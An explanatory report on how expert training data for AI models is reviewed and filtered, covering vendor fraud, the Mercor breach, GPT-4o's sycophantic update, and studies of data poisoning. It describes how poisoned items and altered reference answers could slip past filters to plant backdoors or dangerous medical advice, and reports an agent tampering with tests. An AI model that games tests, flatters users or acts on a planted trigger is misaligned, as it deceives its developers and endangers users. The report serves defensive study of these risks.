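Extra reviewers help only with mistakes that some of them would notice. Suppose experts submit 1,000 tasks, 200 of them faulty, and each reviewer independently catches 70% of the faults without rejecting any good tasks. Two reviewers would then leave 18 faulty tasks among the 818 they accept, or 2.2%. Now suppose 40 of the faults reflect a misconception shared by the whole profession, so no reviewer catches them, and each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the other 160. Each still catches 70% overall, but two reviewers would leave about 42 faulty tasks, or 5.0% of those accepted. A third reviewer would reduce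 the rate to 0.7% in the first case but only to 4.8% in the second.

### Hidden test items

Vendors also mix in items whose answers they already know, often called gold items, to catch people who aren't doing the work properly. Suppose an annotator has to pick the better of two responses in each item, 20 of the items are gold, and the pass mark is 16. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance.

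Gold items work less well for long answers, because a case report or a rubric rarely has one correct form for software to compare it against. They are also a weak defence against an annotator who behaves honestly almost all the time. If 5% of items are gold and a malicious annotator tampers with 10 ordinary-looking items out of 1,000, the chance that none of the 10 is gold is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If one of them is gold, the tampering looks like an ordinary mistake.

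### What agreement statistics measure

A vendor may report how often two reviewers agree as evidence of quality. This figure can be misleading if one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two physicians review the same 100 rubrics and each accepts 90 of them. Even if each chose which 10 to reject at random, they would agree on 82 rubrics on average.

| | Second physician accepts | Second physician rejects | Total |
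|---|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First physician rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 rubrics, which sounds good. But if each had accepted 90 at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. In the table, $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is $(0.84 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the physicians had each accepted half of the rubrics and still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68.

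Banerjee and colleagues report both raw agreement and kappa for their comparisons of chat answers. Two members of the team agreed on 80% of 50 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.58. Two LLM judges agreed on 84% of a larger set, but their kappa was only 0.44, probably because the judges usually favoured the same side. The two statistics imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 71% for the judges and 52% for the people.

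Summaries were harder to judge. The two people agreed on 60% of them, with a kappa of 0.21, which is not reliably better than chance with only 50 comparisons. The main LLM judge agreed with one person 78% of the time and with the other 66%, so it agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other. If every comparison had a winner, these percentages imply that all three agreed on 26 of the 50. The judge did respectably by the usual standard, but that standard is low when people don't agree on what makes a good summary.

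Kappa can be low even when reviewers are careful. Suppose only 2% of rubrics are faulty and two reviewers, working independently, are each right 95% of the time. They agree on 90.5% of rubrics, but because both accept nearly everything, kappa is only 0.25. Customers can more easily distinguish this from carelessness if the vendor reports the full table of both reviewers' decisions, rather than only kappa or only the agreement rate.

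Experts agree with each other on open-ended work about as often as general annotators do. The annotators who labelled training data for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. For GDPval, professionals comparing pieces of work from their own occupation agreed about 71% of the time, and the physicians in *ClinAlign* about 70%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

Reviewers can all agree on a wrong answer. In the acidosis case, two physicians might both accept a rubric that rewards giving the whole 780 mEq at once. A vendor can also raise agreement without improving accuracy, for example by showing the second reviewer the first one's verdict or by dropping reviewers who often dissent. Agreement mainly shows whether the instructions are clear and people are following them. To check whether the answers are right, someone has to compare them with something outside the group, such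 as a patient's outcome, a formal proof or a program that runs.

### Trial runs against a model

Before delivery, a vendor or its customer often has a model attempt each task several times. If every attempt succeeds, the task is too easy to teach the model anything. If every attempt fails, the task may be too hard, or its reference answer may be wrong.

Customers want tasks that their best model can't yet do, but selecting for failure also selects for faults. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions for human review only if leading models had failed them. A question with a wrong official answer passes such a filter almost automatically, since a model that answers correctly appears to fail. If a fraction $f$ of the questions have wrong official answers, and the model solves a fraction $s$ of the sound ones, then among the questions it seems to fail the faulty fraction is

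$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-s)}$$

If 5% of a set's answers are wrong and the questions a model solves are removed, a model that solves half of the sound questions leaves a set in which 9.5% are faulty. The faulty share rises to 34% if the model solves 90% of the sound questions, and to 72% if it solves 98%. Even if the experts are as careful as before, their mistakes make up more of what remains as the model improves. A vendor that sells tasks at the limit of a model's ability therefore needs better review each year to deliver the same quality.

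### Acceptance by the customer

The customer usually can't repeat the whole review, so it inspects a sample and accepts or returns the batch. If 100 randomly chosen tasks contain no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 3%. Finding a few faults leaves a wider range of possible rates. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, four failures among 130 pairs are compatible with a failure rate of about 1% to 8% in the full set.

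Checking a sample of tasks catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If 10 of 10,000 delivered tasks are malicious, an inspector who reads 200 at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one, and must still recognise it as malicious. Developers may run further automatic checks after delivery.

### Spam, traded accounts and chatbot answers

These procedures have failed. In June 2025, Inc. reported, citing internal documents, that Scale AI had struggled with spam on a project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale had reserved the work for experts in particular fields, but unqualified contributors submitted gibberish, wrong information and chatbot text. Scale disputed the report. Such spam is fairly easy to spot when someone reads it, so the failure suggests that for a time there were more submissions than reviewers could check.

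Traded accounts are harder to detect. Business Insider reported in 2025 that people in Facebook groups were selling access to approved contractor accounts, including some on Scale's Outlier platform. The original owner has already passed the identity check and the qualification test, so the vendor records the buyer's work under a qualified person's name. Repeated video checks or login monitoring can catch some of this, but an owner who stays available to pass those checks can rent the account out for longer.

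Annotators also use chatbots and hand in the output as their own work. In a small study in June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using a text classifier and keystroke records, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up later that year on another platform, Prolific, the rate was about 30% when nobody mentioned chatbots. Asking workers not to use them and making copying and pasting difficult reduced the rate by about half.

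These rates are for crowdworkers on short tasks and are three years old. Experts may cheat less because they earn more, they have a reputation to protect, and vendors watch them more closely. But current models write much better medical or legal text than the models of 2023, so a dishonest expert saves more time and is less likely to produce something obviously bad. A rate between 5 and 30% for expert writing seems plausible, though this is a guess.

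When experts use chatbots without declaring it, the human share of the data is smaller than the records show. If 30% of the 20,000 human SFT examples in the invented pipeline came from a chatbot, the human share of items falls from 2.8% to 2.2%. The developer paid $50 for each example, while a model would have produced the same 500 tokens for a quarter of a cent. The accounts would still show 99% of the spending going to human data, although $300,000 of it bought model output.

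Annotators' use of chatbots also undermines the quality checks. Chatbots do very well on gold items, the questions with known answers, so these no longer separate attentive people from inattentive ones. In November 2025 Westwood described an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks used in online surveys. Agreement between annotators also becomes a less reliable sign of quality, because two who consult the same chatbot will agree more often than two who think for themselves. Their labels then have the consistent bias that Lambert associates with model judges, and a developer who believes the labels are human has no reason to look for it.

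Whether an expert who uses a model is cheating depends on the specification. Lyu and colleagues had physicians revise a model's drafts and recorded this. Unrecorded model use makes it harder to count human data or trace a strange pattern in it.

### Faults that survive review

Audits of public benchmarks are the best available evidence of how many mistakes remain after experts check a dataset. SWE-bench Verified is especially useful because OpenAI described the original review. In August 2024, OpenAI had 93 professional developers examine 1,699 programming problems, with three developers looking at each one. They flagged more than two thirds as unsuitable, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest.

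In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16.4% of the full set is faulty. The rate for the full set is probably closer to 16% than to 59%, because problems that models solve regularly must have tests that accept at least some correct solutions.

| Dataset | Audit | Share with faults |
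|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, February 2026, on 138 problems that models often failed | At least 59.4%, or 16.4% of the full 500 if the rest are sound |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, July 2026, on the 731 public tasks | About 30% |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, June 2026 | 42% of problems had errors that the update addressed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | FutureHouse, July 2025, on chemistry and biology | About 29% |

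Mathematicians had reviewed the FrontierMath problems before release, and early second reviews suggested that only about one in twenty contained an error. The much higher figure in 2026 may include errors that didn't change the final answer. It may also reflect better tools, since by then models could solve many of the problems and expose a wrong official answer by consistently reaching a different one. Humanity's Last Exam reports an error rate of about 18% in a similar group of subjects, lower than FutureHouse's estimate, so auditors disagree on what counts as an error.

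Together, the audits suggest that between 15 and 40% of difficult expert tasks still contain a fault after a normal review. All four audits covered evaluation sets, so they give only an indication of the fault rate in training data, and as far as anyone knows the faults they found are honest mistakes. Training tasks get less public scrutiny and probably less review per item, which would raise their fault rate, but many are also easier, which would lower it.

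An accidental fault in a task can do little damage in training. If the official answer is wrong and all 16 of the model's attempts fail, every attempt gets the same score. The algorithm learns only from differences between attempts, so it learns nothing from the task and the developer has wasted some computing time. Faults that reward a particular wrong answer are worse, because the model can learn to produce that answer.

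The fault rate matters for data poisoning mainly because accidental faults make deliberate ones harder to notice. Suppose 16% of 10,000 expert tasks contain accidental faults, and someone adds another 50 tasks with faults designed to cause harm. A perfect audit would find 1,650 faulty tasks, of which about 3% would be malicious. An auditor who fixed them all without investigating their causes would remove the danger but not notice the attack. An ordinary audit would miss many of the malicious tasks, and those it found might not prompt a search for the rest.

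### The Mercor breach

The failures described so far involve people who do or check the work. In March 2026, outsiders got into the systems of Mercor, one of the largest vendors, through software it had installed.

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source library for connecting applications to AI services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that collected login credentials from the computers of anyone who installed the library. Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

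Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken the data. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that the gang claimed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. The gang had a motive to exaggerate these quantities. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan adds that unconfirmed reports also mentioned customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects.

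Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June, after an investigation with Google's security firm Mandiant and others. It said that sensitive information was affected for only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. It added that the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have experts work on the customers' own platforms. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover every customer.

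If the gang did get interviews and passports, it could use them for more than ordinary identity theft. Someone with a doctor's passport, image and recorded voice has much of what they need to register as that doctor with another vendor.

The clearest sign of concern among customers was Meta's decision to pause its work with Mercor while it investigated, which a spokesperson confirmed in April. 茄子 reported on 22 July that the work had not resumed, and Teiss says Meta has ended it. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also says Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. These reports are difficult to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier lab. Other customers seem to have stayed, since Mercor's annualised revenue roughly doubled in the first half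 of the year.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that an attacker distributed another malicious version of LiteLLM in October, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. The attacker used a key that the company behind LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The company had removed the file but failed to cancel the key. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials. Mercor had said in June that it was auditing all its third-party software and regularly replacing its credentials, and both measures would reduce the damage from such an attack.

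For data poisoning, the most important question is whether the intruders in March changed any training data as well as reading it. There is no public evidence that they did, and the gang's behaviour suggests theft for extortion, which gives little reason to alter files secretly. But Mercor's two statements describe only what the intruders accessed or downloaded, not whether they altered anything, and stolen credentials often allow writing as well as reading.

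The breach could have exposed a large amount of data. Mercor's experts would finish about 16,000 tasks in a typical week, on the simple estimate of 410,000 in half a year, and an intruder with the right access could also have reached older tasks in storage. Work done on customers' own platforms would have been safer, unless the stolen credentials also worked there.

Mercor or its customers could check much of this with a method the LiteLLM investigators used. According to Hartman, they computed a digital fingerprint of every release from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and compared it with the original code, which confirmed that nobody had altered those releases. A vendor could do the same with its tasks and rubrics if, before 24 March, it had stored their fingerprints somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. Tasks that experts wrote during the seven days of the intrusion might have no clean copy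 for comparison, so someone would have to ask the experts whether the text on file is what they wrote.

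## How developers filter data before training

Many expert tasks still contain faults after a vendor's review, and model-written data may arrive unreviewed. Developers therefore run their own filters before training, usually starting with those that need the fewest resources. Two technical reports describe these filters in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that also publishes its post-training data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives fewer thresholds but follows one set of programming tasks from raw material to final count.

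### Format, duplicates and benchmark questions

The first filters are simple rules about the text. For SFT, the Olmo 3 team dropped answers with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or too many Chinese characters, and answers that mentioned other model developers. Chinese models such as QwQ and DeepSeek R1 had written much of the text, so without the last rule Olmo might have introduced itself as one of them. That rule can also remove good data, since a correct answer to "Who made ChatGPT?" has to name OpenAI.

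*Olmo 3* gives item counts before and after one such filtering round. Between training its 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models, the team removed answers that gave the model the wrong identity and prompts that a text model can't fulfil, such as requests for a photo. This shrank the SFT set by 0.6%, from 2,268,468 examples to 2,253,916. The round removed 8.2% of WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and nothing from the largest maths source. Even a harmless rule about format can therefore reduce the human share slightly, because people's prompts are messier than generated ones.

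Language checks can continue during training. Microsoft AI gave the model a small bonus for reasoning in English. The bonus shrank with each non-English word and reached zero at 200 such words. This stopped the model from switching between languages, but it also penalised sensible reasoning in Korean about a Korean question.

Next come duplicates. Microsoft AI compared its science, maths and contest programming questions in three passes. The first removed exact copies. The second broke each question into short overlapping strings of characters and measured how many strings two questions have in common:

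$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of strings, and $J$ is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no strings in common. The third pass compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so it could also catch reworded copies. The company says it tuned the thresholds carefully but doesn't publish them.

This method can wrongly discard questions that differ only in a number. Suppose the acidosis question from earlier is 250 characters long and the filter splits it into 246 overlapping strings of five characters. A variant that changes only the patient's weight, from 65 kg to 80 kg, differs in six of them, so $J$ is 240/252, or 0.95. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would discard the variant as a duplicate, although its full correction is 960 mEq instead of 780. A developer that pays for variants has to exempt them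 or set a very high threshold.

Some developers keep duplicate questions on purpose. The Olmo 3 team trained on up to 16 different answers to the same maths question. Microsoft AI found that, for a fixed number of tokens, increasing the number of questions helped more than increasing the number of answers per question.

Data can also be repetitive without containing duplicates. In an intermediate set of 57,819 chat examples, the Olmo 3 team found 1,284 appearances of a character called Natsuki and 1,243 of one called Monika, both from the same video game, because users had written many different role-playing prompts about them. The team capped each character at 10 examples, but could do so only after someone noticed the repetition and thought to count names.

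Developers also remove questions that appear in the benchmarks they will use to test the model. *Olmo 3* describes removing a training item if it contains at least 50% of the eight-token sequences in a test question. If each word is one token, a 44-word question has 37 such sequences. A copy with one word changed in the middle still shares 29 of them, or 78%, so the filter removes it. Changing every eighth word takes only five edits and leaves no shared sequences, so the filter misses the copy. It would also miss a translation.

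This filter also produced false positives. Some matches were stock phrases that many questions share, and many of the maths matches were strings of single symbols. The team inspected the matches by hand and added rules to ignore both kinds.

### Checking answers

When a task has a right answer, developers can check the data by running the code or comparing results. The Olmo 3 team had models write programming problems, solutions and tests, then ran each solution against its tests. It kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests the solution failed.

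This works well if the failed tests were wrong, but the solution could be wrong instead. Suppose a program passes 17 of 20 tests and fails three because it can't handle an empty list. The filter keeps the program and deletes the three tests that expose the bug. Any program with the same bug would then get full marks during reinforcement learning.

Microsoft AI was stricter with contest problems, requiring the reference solution to pass every test. It also looked for wrong reference answers in maths and science questions. When its strongest solver model rarely matched the reference, a judge compared the reference with the model's most common answer, with the two unlabelled and in random order. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the company dropped the question.

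In the earlier example, where 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the model solves 90% of the sound questions, bad references account for 34% of its apparent failures. With 1,000 questions, a judge that is right 85% of the time removes about 42 of the 50 faulty questions and 14 of the 95 sound questions that the model fails. The faulty share of the remaining failures falls to about 8.5%. But the 14 sound questions removed are among the most useful for training, because the strongest model gets them wrong.

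### From 102 million pull requests to 265,617 tasks

The best published count of a whole sequence is for Microsoft AI's software tasks, which start as pull requests on GitHub.

| Step | Items left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million | |
| Accepted into the project, fewer than 15 files, changes to both code and tests, linked to a bug report or similar issue | 4.87 million | 4.8% |
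| An agent built a working copy of the software | 2.08 million | 43% |
| At least one test failed before the programmer's change and passed after it | 745,452 | 36% |
| Task and grader worked again in the training system | 265,617 | 36% |

The 5.5% survival rate that Kili reported is therefore correct if the count starts from the 4.87 million.

The third check, which is the most informative about correctness, runs the project's tests once with only the programmer's new tests added and once with the new code as well. Tests that change from failing to passing show whether a solution fixes the problem, and tests that pass both times show whether it breaks anything else. The last step confirms over several trials that an empty answer fails and the programmer's own fix passes. It also removes tasks whose test results vary between runs.

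Most of the discarded pull requests probably had nothing wrong with them. The first step made over 95% of the cuts, and it removes even an excellent fix if nobody linked it to an issue. The last step rejects some correct fixes because the training system has less memory, stricter time limits or no internet access. A developer can discard this much when the raw material is free and there are 102 million items, but not when the items are expert tasks that cost $1,000 each.

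The published counts cover only the steps before the quality review, in which an agent scored each task on the clarity of its description, its tests, the risk of giving away the solution, and feasibility. Programmers' descriptions were sometimes as vague as "fix things". The agent rewrote the weak ones, which means a task could combine a human fix and human tests with a model-written description. Microsoft AI also had models write new problems for working environments that had failed the quality checks, so some rejected items came back as synthetic data.

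### Reward models and LLM judges

Chat answers, essays and most professional work can't be checked by running a test, so developers score them with a reward model or an LLM judge and keep the better ones. Few developers publish the cut-off score. When Microsoft AI merged its specialist models, it used judges to filter the helpfulness specialist's answers for style, structure and known defects, but it didn't publish the scores or the number of answers removed.

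Good filtering can substantially improve a model's accuracy. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask for missing information. The model reached 44.15% accuracy on one benchmark after SFT on filtered data, compared with 27.20% after SFT on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered pool.

Judges have several known faults, including inconsistency. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, a single vote by the labelling judge matched the majority of its 32 votes 91.9% of the time for helpfulness and 88.1% for summaries. Two votes by the same judge on the same pair would therefore differ roughly 8 to 15% of the time for helpfulness and 12 to 21% for summaries. A filter that uses a single vote per pair would keep a noticeably different dataset each time it ran. Different judges disagree even more often. The study's main judge for evaluation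 and a newer, larger one agreed on only 66% of summaries.

The order of the answers can influence the judge's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Current judges are probably much better, but developers still guard against the problem. Microsoft AI's reward model reads several answers together, and its scores for the later ones were noisier. So the company runs the model once for each answer, putting a different answer first each time, and uses only the first answer's score.

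Judges also tend to favour long answers. Microsoft AI reports that rubric-based feedback pushed its model towards longer answers with more formatting. The company responded by penalising answers whose length fell outside the typical range for the prompt. For style, it had judges give a score of 0, 1 or 2, because the model could more easily exploit finer scales and prompt-specific rubrics.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, matters especially for synthetic data. Lambert also lists it among the known weaknesses of judges. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. They warned that they had too little data to be sure of the effect, and both models are now very old. Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions with verifiable answers and found that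 strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better, though the bias remains when their answers are wrong. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that judges also favour other models trained on the judge's outputs.

If models from the same family generate and filter the data, the filter will tend to keep examples with that family's habits, including its mistakes. It is also a weaker defence against a compromised teacher model, because it might have learned the same behaviour.

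### Selecting by difficulty

The standard way to filter tasks by difficulty is to have the model attempt each one several times, then drop those whose pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) is too high or too low.

The reason is that group-based training methods such as GRPO, which both reports build on, learn only from differences between attempts at the same task. In *Olmo 3* the advantage, which determines whether training makes an attempt more or less likely and how strongly, is

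$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $n$ is the number of attempts.

Suppose the model answers the acidosis question 16 times, with a reward of 1 for the right initial dose and 0 for anything else.

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total size of all 16 advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
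| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 | 1.9 |
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 6.0 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 8.0 |
| 12 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 6.0 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

If all 16 attempts at a task succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the simplest rule is to keep only the tasks where between 1 and 15 attempts succeed.

In practice, filters are usually narrower. Microsoft AI first makes 16 attempts at each task and continues only if the pass rate is between 5 and 80% (1 to 12 successes). It then makes 128 more attempts and requires a pass rate between 10 and 80% (13 to 102 successes). Most unsuitable tasks therefore take only 16 attempts instead of 144. For its smaller reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team made eight attempts at each task before training and dropped tasks with a pass rate above 62.5% (six or more successes). It kept tasks with no successes, but during training it dropped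 any group of attempts that all received the same reward.

Microsoft AI also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives very hard and very easy tasks more weight. A task with one success in 16 then has 48% of the total effect of a task with eight, compared with 23% in the table. The Olmo 3 team left out the division to avoid giving these tasks more weight.

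The filter discards some good tasks by chance. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, the probability that all 16 attempts fail is $0.99^{16}$, or 85%. That task might be what the model should learn next, so it makes sense for a developer to retry rejected tasks after the model improves.

For some chat tasks, the Olmo 3 team used a rougher measure. A small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. The team removed prompts with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.8. The lower limit removes noisy or overly difficult prompts, but it would also remove a prompt whose good answers use different words from the reference.

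### Safety classifiers, privacy classifiers and spot checks

A classifier here is a model that estimates whether a text belongs to a category, such as text with personal information. Microsoft AI dropped every science and maths item that its privacy classifier flagged, but doesn't report the threshold for flagging an item or how many items it dropped.

When the unwanted category is rare, most of the text that even a good classifier discards is harmless. Suppose 1% of a million prompts contain personal information, and the classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It removes 9,500 prompts correctly and 19,800 by mistake, and misses 500 that contain personal information. Medical data would probably lose more harmless prompts than other subjects, because a question about a 50-year-old patient who weighs 65 kg looks more like a private record than a question about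 algebra does.

Developers have to keep some harmful text in the training data because the model learns when to refuse from examples of dangerous requests. Microsoft AI bought such prompts from vendors and generated others with automated attacks. It also collected prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, so that the model wouldn't refuse too often. About 86,000 of the SFT examples for the larger Olmo 3 model come from safety datasets. A strange or hostile prompt is therefore not suspicious in itself, and someone looking for planted examples would have to pick them out from many thousands of legitimate ones.

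Human review usually comes last and mostly covers what an automatic filter has flagged. At Microsoft AI, a model monitored attempts at the software tasks, and reviewers read the cases it flagged. They found that the model attempting the tasks had searched the internet for the original fix, looked for it in the project's saved history, and tampered with the tests. The company then restricted internet access, deleted later versions from the history, and restored the test files before grading. This review was valuable and took little reading, but reviewers don't see problems that the monitor fails to recognise.

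The Olmo 3 team removed some unsuitable prompts by hand and asked each candidate model a set of informal questions. Neither report gives the number of training items that people read.

### What outsiders can check

Closed developers say much less about filtering. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentions filtering for quality, reducing personal information, and using safety classifiers to keep out harmful content. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentions deduplication and classification, and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering. These short passages don't give thresholds, the number of items removed or error rates.

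Legal disclosure adds little information about filtering. In its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which follows the EU template, Microsoft answers the question about whether it cleaned or modified the dataset before training only by ticking "Yes". The company also says that it filtered Copilot users' conversations to remove identifying information, "safety-sensitive content" and nonsensical prompts, but it gives no counts. It doesn't name its data vendors, citing confidentiality.

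The summary is unclear about whether humans wrote any of the SFT completions. Microsoft states that "all SFT completions are model-generated", yet elsewhere it describes models writing reasoning to go with "human-written responses". The first statement may apply only to prompts from Copilot conversations, but an outsider can't tell.

Even the detailed reports don't let outsiders fully check a filter, because measuring its errors requires samples of both the items it removed and the items it kept. Outsiders can inspect the kept items for Olmo 3, whose data is published. For MAI-Thinking-1 and every closed model, they can inspect neither the kept nor the removed items.

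### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Filters examine items one at a time, so they can miss problems that exist only in the data as a whole. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in early May.

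The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Other changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory, may also have contributed, though each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

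Checks before the release failed to stop it. The model did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were positive. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured whether people liked the model, which the training had just optimised for.

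This case shows that feedback from ordinary users can change a widely used model in a way that its developer doesn't notice before release. It isn't data poisoning, because nobody planned it. Filtering individual ratings wouldn't have helped, because a thumbs-up for a kind answer is a valid rating, and the problem came from a small preference that many of the ratings shared.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) later found a similar effect in Olmo 3 with data that has no obvious connection to flattery. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO on preference pairs and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. In half of the main pairs, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. In the other half, a GPT judge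 chose between answers. Training only on the first half produced more sycophancy than training only on the second. The way a developer constructs preference pairs can therefore affect a model's behaviour in ways that filtering their content would not catch.

### Low quality and malice

The filters in this sequence check whether an item is well formed, new, apparently correct and difficult enough to be useful. They tend to reject careless work, but they don't check the intentions of the person or model that produced an item, so a competent attacker can write items that pass.

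The difficulty filter can help the attacker. Suppose the model now recommends the correct initial dose of 150 mEq in 13 of 16 attempts and the dangerous 780 mEq in the other three. With the correct reference answer, the pass rate is 81%, and Microsoft AI's limits would remove the question as too easy. If the attacker changes the reference answer to 780 mEq, the pass rate becomes 19%, so the filter keeps the question and training reinforces the three dangerous answers.

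A blind comparison of the reference with the model's usual answer is most likely to catch this, because a competent judge should prefer 150 mEq. But a low pass rate has to trigger the comparison, and the judge has to know the subject. An attacker could choose a subject in which models are weak. Developers hire experts in such subjects to correct the model, so a disagreement between the two would seem normal.

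Quality scores offer little protection against unsafe answers. Microsoft AI audited answers that broke its safety policies and found that its reward model had given 87.8% of them at least 3 out of 5. The company therefore uses a separate safety judge, and any answer the judge marks as a violation gets the lowest possible reward, whatever its quality. This is a sensible fix for answers that a written policy covers, but a polite, well-organised answer that recommends the wrong dose, or a program with a subtle security hole, may not violate any of the judge's policies.

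Developers deliberately exempt some training text from most of these filters. In the 200,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning models, the team checked the preferred answers for topic and identity but left the rejected answers unfiltered, since a bad answer can provide a useful contrast. DPO trains the model away from whatever the rejected answers have in common. If an attacker put sound safety warnings in many rejected answers, the model could learn to omit such warnings, even though every preferred answer had passed the filters.

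## How much poisoned data is enough, and what filters catch

An attacker whose poisoned items pass the ordinary filters still needs enough of them to change the model. Experiments since 2025 suggest that, for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned items matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a share, which implied that larger datasets were safer because an attacker would have to supply more.

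### A fixed number or a fixed share

The largest test of this idea comes from pre-training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a cue. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

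An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the training data. At that share, poisoning the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that poisoning attacks may be more feasible than people had believed, because attackers don't seem to need a fixed percentage of the data. It also points out that almost anyone can publish text on the web. Post-training data is harder to reach, since an attacker usually has to work for a vendor, break into its systems or control a model that generates data.

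Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, which bears directly on SFT. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply after a cue, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An equation they fitted to the results is

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker needs only four more examples, although the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%.

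The exact counts are less reliable than the trend. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team trained to switch from English to German after a cue, a similar equation implies 32 to 37 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. The number also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model's weights. When the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the required number rose from 20 to 90. Adding 99,000 clean examples had a much smaller effect.

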